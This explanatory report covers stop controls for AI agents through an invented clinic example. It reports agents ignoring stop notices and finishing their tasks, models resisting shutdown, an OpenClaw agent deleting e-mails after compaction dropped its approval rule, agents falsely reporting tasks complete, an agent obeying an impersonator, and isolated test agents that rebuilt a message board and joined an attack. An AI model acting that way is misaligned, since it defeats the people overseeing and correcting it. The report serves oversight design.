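# Kill switches and conversation pauses for AI agents that act for an organisation

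## What the two controls are, and the clinic used as an example

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that lets it send messages, change bookings or use other tools. Organisations have begun to put such agents in direct contact with their clients. At the American health system Advocate Health, agents automate parts of infusion scheduling and of the messaging that prepares patients for treatment (HLTH, 2026). An agent like this can send the wrong message to many patients before anyone notices, so the people responsible for it need a way to stop it.

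Two controls can stop the agent. A clinic-wide switch stops all its actions for the whole organisation. This report uses a clinic as its example, but a bank or a letting agency would have the same switch under another name. A conversation pause stops the agent in one conversation while it goes on working in the others. Neither control deletes anything. Each time somebody uses one of them, the system writes a log entry, called the state record, with the person's name, the time, the reason, and the old and new settings.

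Organisations stop an agent to gain time. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes the stop as a break to assess the damage and find out how the agent went wrong, so that someone can repair it. "Kill switch" is the popular name for the first control, but vendors use it for quite different things. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents*, for instance, monitors the triggers that start an agent, and by default it sends warning e-mails without disabling anything. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) distinguishes the switch, which is only a technical artifact, from the practice of stopping, which requires people with the authority to act and evidence to act on.

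### How an agent's action becomes final

A language model on its own only produces text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the program that has to surround the model before anything happens. This program sends the model a request, identifies any actions requested in the reply, performs them, and reports the results back, repeating the cycle until nothing is left to do. Joshi calls it a harness; this report calls it the agent program. The model's reply is, in Joshi's phrase, "a request, not a decision". The agent program also holds the credentials, and the model itself has no password for the booking system and no connection to the phone company.

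Typing "stop" into the conversation does not reliably stop an agent, because it only gives the model more text to respond to, and the next reply may still contain another request. A dependable control sits in the ordinary software around the model, which can block a request whatever the model writes.

Take an agent that reminds patients of their appointments by text message. Each reminder travels like this:

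1. The model writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool (here, the one for sending text messages), a phone number and the wording.
2. The agent program checks that the agent may use this tool and carries out the call, which in this case means putting the message in a queue.
3. The message waits its turn.
4. A sending program takes the message from the queue and hands it to the phone provider, an outside company.
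5. The provider delivers it to the patient's phone.

After step 2, the model has no further part. It has received the result "queued" and may be idle or busy with other patients. Halting the model at that stage leaves the queue running. Perez warns about this sort of case, where a stop at one point may leave the activity going elsewhere.

After some point on this path, the tool that performed the action can no longer revoke it by itself. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) calls this the commit point. Its examples are an e-mail handed off for delivery and a request that captures a payment. Preparing an action or submitting it to a check does not count as carrying it out. For the text message, the commit point is the handover in step 4. The message may take a few more seconds to reach the phone, and the provider might agree to drop it, but the clinic can no longer take it back alone.

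The commit point is less clear for bookings. Staff can reverse a change in the clinic's own calendar a minute later without anyone noticing, but not once the patient has received a confirmation or another patient has taken the vacant slot. The commit point therefore depends on what else the agent has triggered, and a clinic has to work it out for each tool it gives the agent.

### The clinic at 09:12

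The clinic is invented, and its numbers stay the same throughout. At 09:00 the agent writes and queues 1,200 appointment reminders, all containing a wrong instruction about fasting. A patient who follows it may turn up unprepared and go home without the test, or may fast for no reason. The queue releases 30 messages a minute. Staff notice the mistake at 09:10 and press the clinic-wide switch at 09:12.

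| Time | What happens | Messages gone | Messages waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent queues the reminders | 0 | 1,200 |
| 09:10 | Staff notice the mistake | 300 | 900 |
| 09:12 | Staff press the switch | 360 | 840 |
| 09:40 | The queue would run empty if nobody acted | 1,200 | 0 |

A message is "gone" once it has passed the commit point. Sixty messages went out in the two minutes between noticing the problem and pressing the switch. No switch can affect the 360 messages already gone, but the clinic can still stop the other 840, provided the stop takes effect at the queue and not only at the model. Those 840 then become held messages, which are ready to send but kept unsent.

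Meanwhile, the agent has 40 other conversations open with patients who have written to the clinic about something else and are waiting for a reply. At 09:12, nobody knows of a problem in any of these conversations.

### What "stop" can mean

Everyday speech runs several different acts together, and they differ mostly in what they leave behind.

Here, stopping means that from a certain moment the agent takes no further action, and everything it has written, queued and recorded stays where it is. Under Joshi's version of the rule, the agent program starts no new tool and sends the model no new request after a stop. Joshi's own program passed its tests on this central rule but still failed the full checklist item on stopping.

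A pause is meant to end, so the system has to prepare for the agent to resume. *Agent-First Tool API*, a 2026 design for business software, sets out the steps for an action that needs a person's approval. The system first saves the complete context of the action: the tool, its parameters, the records it refers to and an assessment of the risk. It then suspends that line of work. If the approver agrees, the work resumes from exactly the same point. If not, the agent receives the refusal and the reason for it. A conversation pause has to do something similar for a whole conversation, but a member of staff may have written to the patient in the meantime, leaving the saved context out of date when the agent returns. The clinic-wide switch stops more than a conversation pause does, but it is just as reversible.

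Cancelling ends one piece of work for good. *Agentao* (2026) describes another agent program, in which a user can cancel a turn (everything the agent does in response to one message), a single tool call or a background task. Each cancellation leaves an end record, and the model receives a notice that the call did not go through, with an instruction not to try again by other means. Cancelling is often the quickest remedy available. A ServiceNow support post recommends trying it first when an agent's workflow goes wrong, because any user can do it from an on-screen menu without an administrator. But the agent can still start the next task. If staff at the clinic cancelled only the reminder job, the agent could give the same wrong instruction a minute later to a patient who asked about fasting in one of the 40 conversations.

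An organisation can also withdraw an agent's access. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises in IT Brew to give each agent its own identity, limit what that identity can reach, and revoke the access if necessary. This works even when the agent program itself is faulty. However, a message already in the queue may still leave under the sending program's credentials instead of the agent's, and somebody has to restore the access before work can resume. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), a system for containing faults among several cooperating agents, separates the two kinds of measure for this reason. Its operators can place a reversible hold on a task, its output or a single queued message, or permanently revoke a permission or credential.

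The remaining option is deletion, which means removing the agent's configuration, conversations, logs or queue. Someone in a hurry may well choose it, since a deleted agent looks thoroughly stopped. Suppose that at 09:12 a member of staff deletes the reminder batch and everything belonging to it. The 840 messages do not go out, but the clinic no longer knows which 360 patients received the wrong instruction, so it cannot write to them. The 840 patients still need a correct reminder, and the list of their names was deleted with the batch. Nobody can trace whether the mistake came from a faulty template, an outdated leaflet or something the model made up, so nobody can be confident that tomorrow's batch will be right. If the conversations are deleted too, the staff who take over the 40 patients have to ask each of them to start again, and whatever those patients had already told the clinic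 about their medication or symptoms is lost.

Deletion may not even end the activity. Zhan and colleagues recall the incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, under test and supposedly isolated from one another, turned a shared software repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days newly started agents had built another board, and about 700 of them went on to join an attack on the software company Hugging Face. A reminder service is a far humbler thing, but the mistake is the same in kind: wiping removes the traces of a fault and can leave its cause in place. The better habit is the one Joshi describes, a log for each conversation to which the program only ever adds, and from which it can rebuild everything else. (The law offers little guidance here: of the forty legal and policy instruments that Perez surveyed, none gives a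 complete account of what must be preserved when a system stops.)

### How much to stop

A clinic can stop its agent at three levels. Stopping it across the whole organisation keeps the 840 reminders in the queue and leaves the 40 patients without further answers from the agent. Staff could instead block one type of action, such as outgoing reminders, and let the 40 conversations continue. They could also pause a single conversation. This does not help with a batch that goes to 1,200 people, but it is the right tool when the problem is confined to that conversation, such as when the agent has confused a patient with someone of the same name.

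An experiment by Zhan and colleagues gives an idea of what each choice costs. They ran a smart-home service in which an assistant answered questions and operated a desk lamp, while a separate automation controlled two other devices. They then planted a corrupted entry in the schedule that the assistant read, and raised the alarm 15 seconds after the assistant had begun serving. By then about seven faulty lamp commands had already taken effect. What happened afterwards depended on the level:

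- With no intervention, another 13 faulty lamp commands went through. Rejecting the bad schedule at its source changed nothing, since the assistant had already read it.
- Stopping the assistant and everything working with it prevented all 13, at the price of having no assistant.
- Blocking every device command also prevented all 13, and it stopped the blameless automation as well, whose 10 commands fell to none.
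- Withdrawing only the assistant's permission to operate the lamp prevented all 13 and kept the automation's 10. But the assistant went on talking, and gave about 33 answers that rested on the corrupted schedule.

The figures are averages over five runs on the researchers' own test system, which involved a lamp rather than patients, so they do not apply directly to the clinic. The pattern does seem to apply, though. Blocking one type of action is precise and causes little disruption when staff know where the fault lies, but when they do not, the same fault can continue in another channel. At 09:12 the clinic's staff have seen the wrong sentence but do not know where it came from. If it came from a leaflet that the agent also consults when patients ask questions, blocking the reminders would leave 40 conversations in which it could appear again. This is a reason to use the widest level first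 and a narrower one once someone has found the cause.

### How common these controls are

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, 13 of which are platforms for automating business workflows. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30. It found none for four agents that work autonomously: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. All but the Alibaba product are business platforms, which a clinic might use to build a reminder service. According to the index, the only options on business platforms are sometimes to stop all agents or to take the agent out of service altogether. This suggests that an equivalent of the clinic-wide switch is easier to find than an equivalent of the conversation pause.

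These counts are based on what developers had made public by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues wrote to the companies, but only four sent substantive comments. The researchers ran no tests, so a product may have a stop that isn't documented, or a documented stop that doesn't work. Khan tested six open-source frameworks for building agents and found that none fully delivered what the names of their pause, cancel and timeout functions imply. The index also leaves out products made for a single field, so an appointment agent sold only to clinics would not appear. The market has changed since then. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) covers a product that its maker says stops one agent and leaves the others running, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) mentions one from Salesforce's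 MuleSoft that targets the resources agents depend on.

Health systems themselves have published very little. Awesome Capital's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026), a repost of an article from the trade journal Becker's Hospital Review, reports that UCHealth in Colorado uses agents for scheduling, billing and administrative documentation, with full audit logs, strict permissions, no access to medical orders and "an immediate kill switch". The wording is the reporter's, not a quotation from Richard Zane, the UCHealth executive interviewed, and the article does not explain what the switch stops, how quickly it works, or what happens to messages already queued. Kathy Azeez-Narain of Hoag, a two-hospital system in California that had not yet deployed agents, told the journal that the oversight infrastructure for full deployment "doesn't broadly exist yet", and named audit trails among the things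 Hoag was building first.

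## Deciding who may stop the agent, on what signs, and what must keep running

How soon the clinic presses the switch after noticing the fasting mistake depends mostly on decisions it made long before. If the receptionist who spots the mistake is allowed to press the switch, she only has to reread the message and find the button. If only the practice manager is allowed to, and she is in a meeting until 09:30, the agent will have sent 900 messages by then.

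Perez divides stopping into four questions: what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. A clinic should write down its answers to the last three before it buys or builds anything, because they determine what the software has to do.

### Who may press the switch

The best argument for giving the switch to everyone comes from a much simpler machine. An escalator has a stop button that anyone may press without asking. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. As Perez recounts, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly, but none pressed the marked button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator at 5:21, and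 the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. (The campaign may not deserve all the credit, since the death itself had been in the news.)

Permission to stop the agent is therefore not enough. Even trained professionals with a clear rule hesitate. Pilots must break off an unstable landing approach and go around, but according to a study that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of cases. A clinic that wants its receptionists to use the switch has to say it expects them to, let them practise, and never blame anyone for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

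The main argument against letting anyone stop an agent is that some stops will be needless. An emergency stop on an escalator acts at once and can injure the people riding it. Washington's transit authority at first didn't publicise its stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and it put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. The British rail operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Where a sudden stop is itself dangerous, lawmakers have divided the authority. Under the rule California adopted for oil refineries after a fire in 2012, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

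The clinic-wide switch is more like an escalator's stop button than a refinery's emergency shutdown. Stopping a refinery abruptly can cause the release its operators want to prevent. The clinic's switch deletes nothing, and a needless stop makes 40 patients wait for an answer. When anyone present can press an escalator button, it may be impossible to find out afterwards who did, but the clinic's state record shows who used the switch and why. The clinic can therefore deal with misuse when it happens and doesn't have to prevent it by restricting access to the switch.

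Any member of staff should be able to stop the agent, but only a few named people should be able to restart it. A wrong stop causes a few minutes of waiting, whereas a wrong restart at 09:12 would release the 840 held messages. Whoever restarts the agent also has to know what went wrong, which the receptionist may not. An opinion piece in Gulf News points out that this knowledge may be divided between engineers, who can disconnect a system, and business colleagues, who can better judge the consequences. It recommends deciding before an incident who may stop the agent's work and who may approve a restart.

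This arrangement works less well in a chain of thirty clinics that share one agent, because a receptionist in one branch could stop it for all of them. There, it makes sense to let anyone stop the agent for their own branch and a duty manager stop it everywhere. If the clinic gives the agent work in which an abrupt stop could hurt someone, the refinery rule is the better model. If the agent is part of bought software, the vendor may have a switch too. IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT may use it, and the contract is the place to settle that.

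### How often a stop goes unused

Escalators and aircraft are only analogies, but Perez has tried to measure what happens with AI, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each read the reports on 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. They recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements partly by rules fixed beforehand and partly by hand, and excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm.

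Of the 1,213 incidents that remained, 972, or about 80%, involved no stop at all. In 340 of these, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible with legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) that was missing. But among autonomous systems, technology was what was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Only 32 of the 241 stops that did happen used a built-in cut-off. In the rest, companies withdrew a product, regulators or courts intervened, or platforms or cloud providers cut off a service.

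The 80% is not a failure rate for stop buttons, because the database collects incidents that went wrong, and a stop that averted harm seldom makes the news. Perez also counted a withdrawal after the harm was complete as no stop. The count of 340 unused stops is even less reliable. The two models gave the same feasibility rating in only 60% of incidents, and most of the differences were over whether a stop was available or merely possible. When no other rule settled such a case, Perez counted the stop as available, so 340 may well be too high. Matching ratings were not always reliable either. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models' ratings matched and changed five. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved autonomous systems, and two-thirds of those were cases of physical harm, so the data include few cases similar to an agent that texts patients. For a clinic, the survey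 supports only the conclusion that people sometimes leave available stops unused and that a plan should allow for this.

### Keeping strangers away from the switch

An organisation can let all staff press the switch without letting anyone who writes to the agent stop it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents e-mail accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and had twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. The trick failed in the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, because Discord's user IDs stay the same when a name changes and the agent detected the mismatch. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier exchange. This time the agent accepted the name and tone as sufficient proof of identity,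 and it complied with orders to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and settings, and reassign administrative access.

Perez retells this as the story of an agent that obeyed a stranger, and leaves out the failed first attempt. That attempt matters for a clinic, because it shows that the agent could check an identity and that the protection disappeared with the change of channel. Patients reach a clinic by text message, web chat and e-mail, and the agent may start each new conversation with no memory of the others. (The case was a deliberate attack by researchers, several of whom had tried and failed before one succeeded, so it demonstrates a weakness and gives no idea of how often it would occur.)

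Asking the agent to double-check does not solve the problem. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points to two other cases from the same experiment. In one, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the unauthorised person who had requested it. In the other, two agents rightly distrusted an e-mail, but then tried to verify the owner by requesting confirmation from the same account that might have been hijacked.

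The switch should therefore be in the staff's own system, behind a staff login. The agent should not be able to operate it or decide whether a command is genuine. If the agent could operate the switch, anyone with a phone could message it claiming to be the senior doctor and ask it to stop the reminders or, worse, resume them. Perez also concludes that, for AI systems in general, the checks on identity and authority and the stop itself should all work independently of the agent.

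Requiring a login, though, can prevent the person who notices a problem from stopping the agent. One of Perez's scenarios is an agent that lets an oven overheat when the only person at home is a child with no account. The clinic's equivalent is a locum doctor on a Saturday who notices the wrong instruction and has no login yet. For physical equipment, Perez wants a manual control that anyone can use without credentials. Text messages are less dangerous than an overheating oven, so a clinic can manage with a posted phone number for someone on duty who has a login. The agent would send another 60 messages during a two-minute call, which is tolerable if it happens rarely.

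### Which signs justify a stop

A staff member who reads a wrong medical instruction in an outgoing message has enough evidence to stop the agent. They do not need to know what caused the mistake or how many patients have received it.

Patients may notice even sooner, but their complaints go to the agent. A patient who replies that her doctor told her to eat normally might get a polite apology from the agent, and no human would hear of it. The clinic should use ordinary software to send a person any reply that disputes a reminder. It should not rely on the agent's own account, since Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete while the state of the system contradicted it. Perez sees a similar gap in the law. Railway rules give weight to a passenger's alarm, but under almost all the AI rules Perez examined, the information that can lead to a stop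 comes from the company responsible for the system.

The clinic has to decide how sure staff must be before they stop the agent. Suppose a patient rings at 09:05 to report that the fasting instruction is wrong, and checking with a nurse takes ten minutes. The clinic can stop the agent and then check, or check first and stop it only if the patient is right.

- **Stopping first** makes up to 40 patients wait ten minutes longer, which is 400 minutes of waiting. The reminders also leave ten minutes late, which does no harm if the appointments are days away.
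- **Checking first** costs nothing if the patient is mistaken. If the patient is right, another 300 wrong messages go out. Assume that each takes 20 minutes to put right, counting the time of both staff and patient. That makes 6,000 minutes.

If *p* is the probability that the report is correct, stopping first is better whenever *p* × 6,000 is greater than 400, which means *p* is above about 7%. The 20 minutes per correction is a guess that each clinic should replace with its own figure. With five minutes per correction, the threshold rises to 400 ÷ 1,500, about 27%. The calculation leaves out any harm to a patient who follows the instruction, and including it would lower the threshold. In either case, a single specific report of a wrong medical instruction, from anyone, is enough to stop first and check afterwards, but a complaint about too many texts is not.

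A low threshold for stopping the agent means many false alarms. A clinic that acts on reports with a one-in-fifteen chance of being right will stop its agent needlessly fourteen times for each justified stop. Managers have to accept this openly, because staff who have met with annoyance after five false alarms will hesitate to raise another.

An automatic limit on the sending rate would have missed the fasting mistake, because the queue releases 30 messages a minute whether the text is right or wrong. A more useful limit compares the number of reminders with the number of appointments. If the calendar holds 1,200 appointments, ordinary software could accept 1,320 reminders, a margin of 10%, and hold the rest. This would catch an agent stuck in a loop that began writing to everyone a second time. A false alarm would do little harm. If a doctor falls ill and 200 patients need a second message,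 the last 80 messages wait until someone approves them. In IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends watching for sudden spikes in the agent's calls to other systems, unusually large withdrawals of data and repeated refusals of permission. Like the limit on reminders, these signs would not reveal an agent that sends the usual number of messages with one wrong sentence in each.

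The clinic also has to decide what happens when an alarm sounds and nobody reacts. Gulf News reports that under OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts, the activity should pause unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Railways already applied the same principle in 1898, when a London driver who ran over a detonator, a small warning charge on the rail, had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The principle suits a clinic, but 30 minutes is too long because 900 messages would go out in that time. It is safer to hold outgoing batches immediately until a person releases them.

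An alarm also has to make sense to the person who hears it. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The cause was a toxic chemical, and four workers died. An alert that reads "1,321 reminders for 1,200 appointments, sending halted, call the duty manager" is less likely to be misinterpreted than "threshold exceeded".

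### The safe state

On the night of 5 July 2013, a freight train loaded with crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When a fire broke out in that locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Perez uses the disaster to argue that halting a system is different from leaving it in a safe condition. Afterwards, regulators wrote rules on how to secure a train that has stopped.

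A clinic's safe state is the condition the service should be in after a stop, including who answers people who write or call. Besides the patients in the 40 open conversations, others will write in the next hour. Before the stop, a message about chest pain would have received some reply, and perhaps a transfer to a nurse. If the clinic stops the agent and nobody reads the inbox, the message just sits there. A reasonable safe state for this clinic would look like this:

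- Messages still arrive by every channel, and the system stores them.
- A named member of staff reads them, looking for urgent ones first.
- Everyone who writes or calls learns that a person will answer, roughly when, and which number to ring in an emergency.
- Staff can still send messages and change bookings by hand.
- The log keeps recording.

The notice to patients is itself an outgoing message, so the switch has to let it through. Ordinary software has to send it, with wording that a person approved in advance. Patients who hear nothing will write again, jam the phone line or turn up in person. A London Underground incident in 2013 shows the risk of leaving people without a visible response. Smoke filled a carriage of a train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked as designed, but the passengers saw no response and could not open the doors, and about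 thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

The safe state also needs staff. One receptionist who spends 30 seconds on each of the 40 conversations can pick out the urgent ones in 20 minutes. Answering all of them at four minutes each takes two receptionists 80 minutes, during which new messages come in. If the clinic cannot spare two people, it should not promise normal service. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should be obliged to provide the people they serve with a defined minimum during an AI stoppage, such as enough capacity to triage patients. Perez also finds that existing continuity rules do not require organisations to be able to deliver the service without AI. The clinic can set its own minimum, such as having a person look at every message within 20 minutes and answer the non-urgent ones by the end of the day. At night, when no receptionist is there, the minimum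 may be a recorded message that directs callers to the out-of-hours service.

### How abruptly to stop

The international machinery standard IEC 60204-1, as Perez summarises it, defines a category 0 stop as the immediate removal of power, and a category 1 stop as a controlled stop followed by the removal of power. Similarly, some escalators slow gradually to a stop in ordinary use but stop at once when someone presses the emergency button.

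For an agent, "power" is best understood as the ability to act, meaning the credentials and connections through which the agent program carries out tool calls. Switching off the model is not the equivalent of cutting the power, since the queue would go on sending. With that translation, the two categories suit different parts of the clinic's work:

| What the agent is doing | Suitable stop | Reason |
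|---|---|---|
| Reminders wait in the queue | Immediate cut (category 0) | A message that waits loses nothing |
| The agent is composing a reply to a patient | Immediate cut (category 0) | Nobody has received the half-written text, and staff can take over |
| The agent is moving a booking | Controlled stop, then cut (category 1) | The agent may have given up the old slot without yet taking the new one |

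The controlled stop needs a time limit because it relies on the agent program to finish or undo the booking change properly, and that program may be what has failed. The clinic could allow ten seconds, then cut the connection even if the change is unfinished and give staff a list of bookings to check by hand. Always cutting the connection immediately would be simpler to build, and would be good enough for a clinic whose agent only sends reminders.

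### What the law requires

Few laws require anyone to be able to stop an AI system. Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, and found a binding stop requirement in seven. These are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU act, the older of the two Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four provide for suspending a service or restricting its use. The count depends on Perez's own definition of a stop requirement, and Perez says the list is probably not exhaustive. The survey also excludes laws that regulate an existing activity that now involves AI, so a clinic may have duties under health law that the survey does not cover.

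Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider, typically the company that sells the system, to build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Article 26(5) requires the deployer, here the clinic, to monitor the system. If the clinic has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the supervising authority without undue delay. Neither article specifies who in the clinic may order the halt or what a safe state is. The act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs.

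Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but amendments to the act postponed them. The amendments have been in force since 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that fall under EU product-safety law.

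It is also doubtful whether a reminder agent is high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in Annex III. An agent that tells patients about appointments somebody else has made does not seem to decide on anyone's access to care. The answer is less clear for an agent that chooses who gets the early slot or which message counts as urgent. A clinic that plans to add such tasks should get legal advice first, because a change of settings could make the same software high-risk.

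In the United States, the nearest general guidance is voluntary. Item Manage 2.4 of the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for mechanisms "in place and applied" to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system. An organisation that adopts the framework can use this item as a checklist entry but faces no fine for ignoring it.

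California's PAUSE Act, a failed 2026 bill on companion chatbots, would have required something close to a conversation pause. If a user gave a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, the operator would have had to keep the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers above a threshold of computing power and revenue to be able to stop running a model, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after a defined incident. The bill has not become law, and it would place no obligations on a clinic that rents an agent.

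It could still stop the clinic's agent if the government ordered the developer to shut off the model the agent ran on. Something similar has already happened without the bill. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. Worldwide access to the publicly released model returned on 1 July. A clinic whose agent depended on that model would have needed its safe state for almost three weeks, even though nobody at the clinic had chosen to stop the agent.

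## Choosing where the stop takes effect

When the receptionist presses the switch at 09:12, the stop can take effect in any of five places: the model, if it follows an instruction to stop; the program that runs the model; a check just before each message leaves; the systems that accept the agent's credentials; or the network and the phone provider. These places differ in how much they stop, how soon, and what else stops working along with the agent. At the clinic, the choice determines whether the 840 queued reminders still go out.

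### An instruction to the model

The simplest way to stop an agent is to send it a message telling it to stop. This needs no new software and doesn't affect anything else, but models often carry on anyway. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measures how often they do.

In one experiment, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, had to check a server's health and write a summary. The job took several commands (for disk space, memory, running time and the busiest programs), so the agent always had work left when it was told to stop. After the first or second command, a notice told it to issue no further commands and report what it had done so far. In 20 trials the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, and in another 20 it arrived as a message in the conversation.

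The agents kept working after the stop notice in all 40 trials, running about two and a half more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the job. None mentioned the notice when it appeared at the end of a command's output, while all 20 that received it as a message did, though they tended to finish the job first. An agent's acknowledgement of an order to stop is therefore no evidence that it has stopped.

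Other models behave differently. Munirathinam repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, placing the notice in the command output, and Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 trials (80%). With so few trials, its true rate could lie anywhere between 56% and 94%. GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. The same model may also comply in one situation and not in another. In a separate experiment, a notice at login, before the agent had begun, told automated agents to keep out. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials and Gemini in 11.

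A competing instruction can also outweigh the notice. When the agent's opening instructions said that the server's owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials despite the notice at login. That may be the right behaviour for an agent with real permission, but a clinic's agent always has a standing instruction to do its job. Asking agents to slow down instead of stopping did not help. They ran about as many commands as agents that saw no notice, although the task was so short that there was little to slow down.

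Most of these models are old, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models may comply more often, but a clinic that relied on an instruction would have to retest it whenever the vendor changed the model. Researchers have also found that some models resist shutdown when they still have a task to finish.

An instruction has two further drawbacks for the clinic. The agent holds its 40 conversations separately, so the instruction would have to reach every one of them, and even if they stopped at Gemini's rate of 80%, about eight would continue. The instruction also would not stop the reminders, because the model finished with those at 09:00.

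A case from February 2026 shows the risk of relying on an instruction to restrain an agent. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had connected her e-mail to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she explained that this had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent program shortens the earlier conversation to fit what the model can read at once. Her instruction was lost in the process, and the agent began deleting her e-mails.

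Yue was away from the computer and tried to stop the agent from her phone. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute after that. The agent kept issuing commands until she ran to the computer and "killed all the processes on the host", as she wrote in a message reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. This account rests on her own posts and screenshots. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says more cautiously that the agent attempted to delete e-mails.

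OpenClaw apparently had a working stop command all along. PC Gamer quotes a reply to Yue on X saying that the single word "stop" makes the agent abort whatever it is doing. Yue had used the word only as part of longer messages. OpenClaw treats certain phrases as a command to abort only when they make up the whole message, and leaves anything else for the model to interpret as ordinary text.

Within days, OpenClaw (2026) lengthened the list of stop phrases in version 2026.2.24. The release notes don't mention Yue, but the additions include "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that". The program also began to accept exclamation marks and stop words in several other languages. A phrase still has to be the entire message. This prevents a false stop at "don't stop until the inbox is empty", but may also mean that "Stop don't do anything" still goes to the model. A button would spare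 someone in a hurry from having to guess the right wording.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed both problems in interim advice on autonomous agents in August 2026. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions during long tasks because compaction may lose them. It also tells organisations to combine instructions with technical controls rather than rely on prompting alone.

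### The agent program's loop

If the agent program checks the switch before each step of its loop, it can break off the work whatever the model has written.

Munirathinam compared this kind of stop with an instruction, using six models on a simulated task. Each model went through 20 trials in which the notice only appeared in a tool's result. In another 20, a small program, the interceptor, searched every tool result for the notice and ended the loop as soon as it found one. With the notice alone, the agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials (23%). Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, and none of the other five models stopped in more than five. Those five included Claude Sonnet 5, which is much newer than GPT-4o. With the interceptor, all 120 trials ended without another tool call. In 60 further trials without a notice, the interceptor never stopped the agent.

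The result of 120 out of 120 follows from the interceptor's design, as Munirathinam acknowledges. Once the interceptor ends the loop, nothing is left to send the model another request or carry out its tool calls, so no model could have continued. The trials did test whether the interceptor could handle output from six real models, including replies with several tool calls at once, but they don't show that loop stops in general work every time. Khan's poor results with open-source frameworks are a reason for a clinic to test its own framework.

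A loop stop takes effect at the program's next check, which may be a few seconds away if a tool is still running. Munirathinam's interceptor reads the notice in a tool's result, so that tool has already acted by then. A loop stop also covers only what happens inside the loop. It doesn't affect an agent running outside the interceptor's loop, as Munirathinam notes, or any other program acting on the agent's earlier requests. At the clinic, a loop stop alone would stop the agent from writing in the 40 conversations, but the sending program would still send every message in the queue.

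### A send gate

A send gate is a check outside the agent that every outgoing action must pass immediately before it takes effect. For the reminders, it belongs between the queue and the phone provider. The sending program takes a message from the queue and checks the switch. If the switch is set to stop, the program holds the message; otherwise, it hands the message to the provider.

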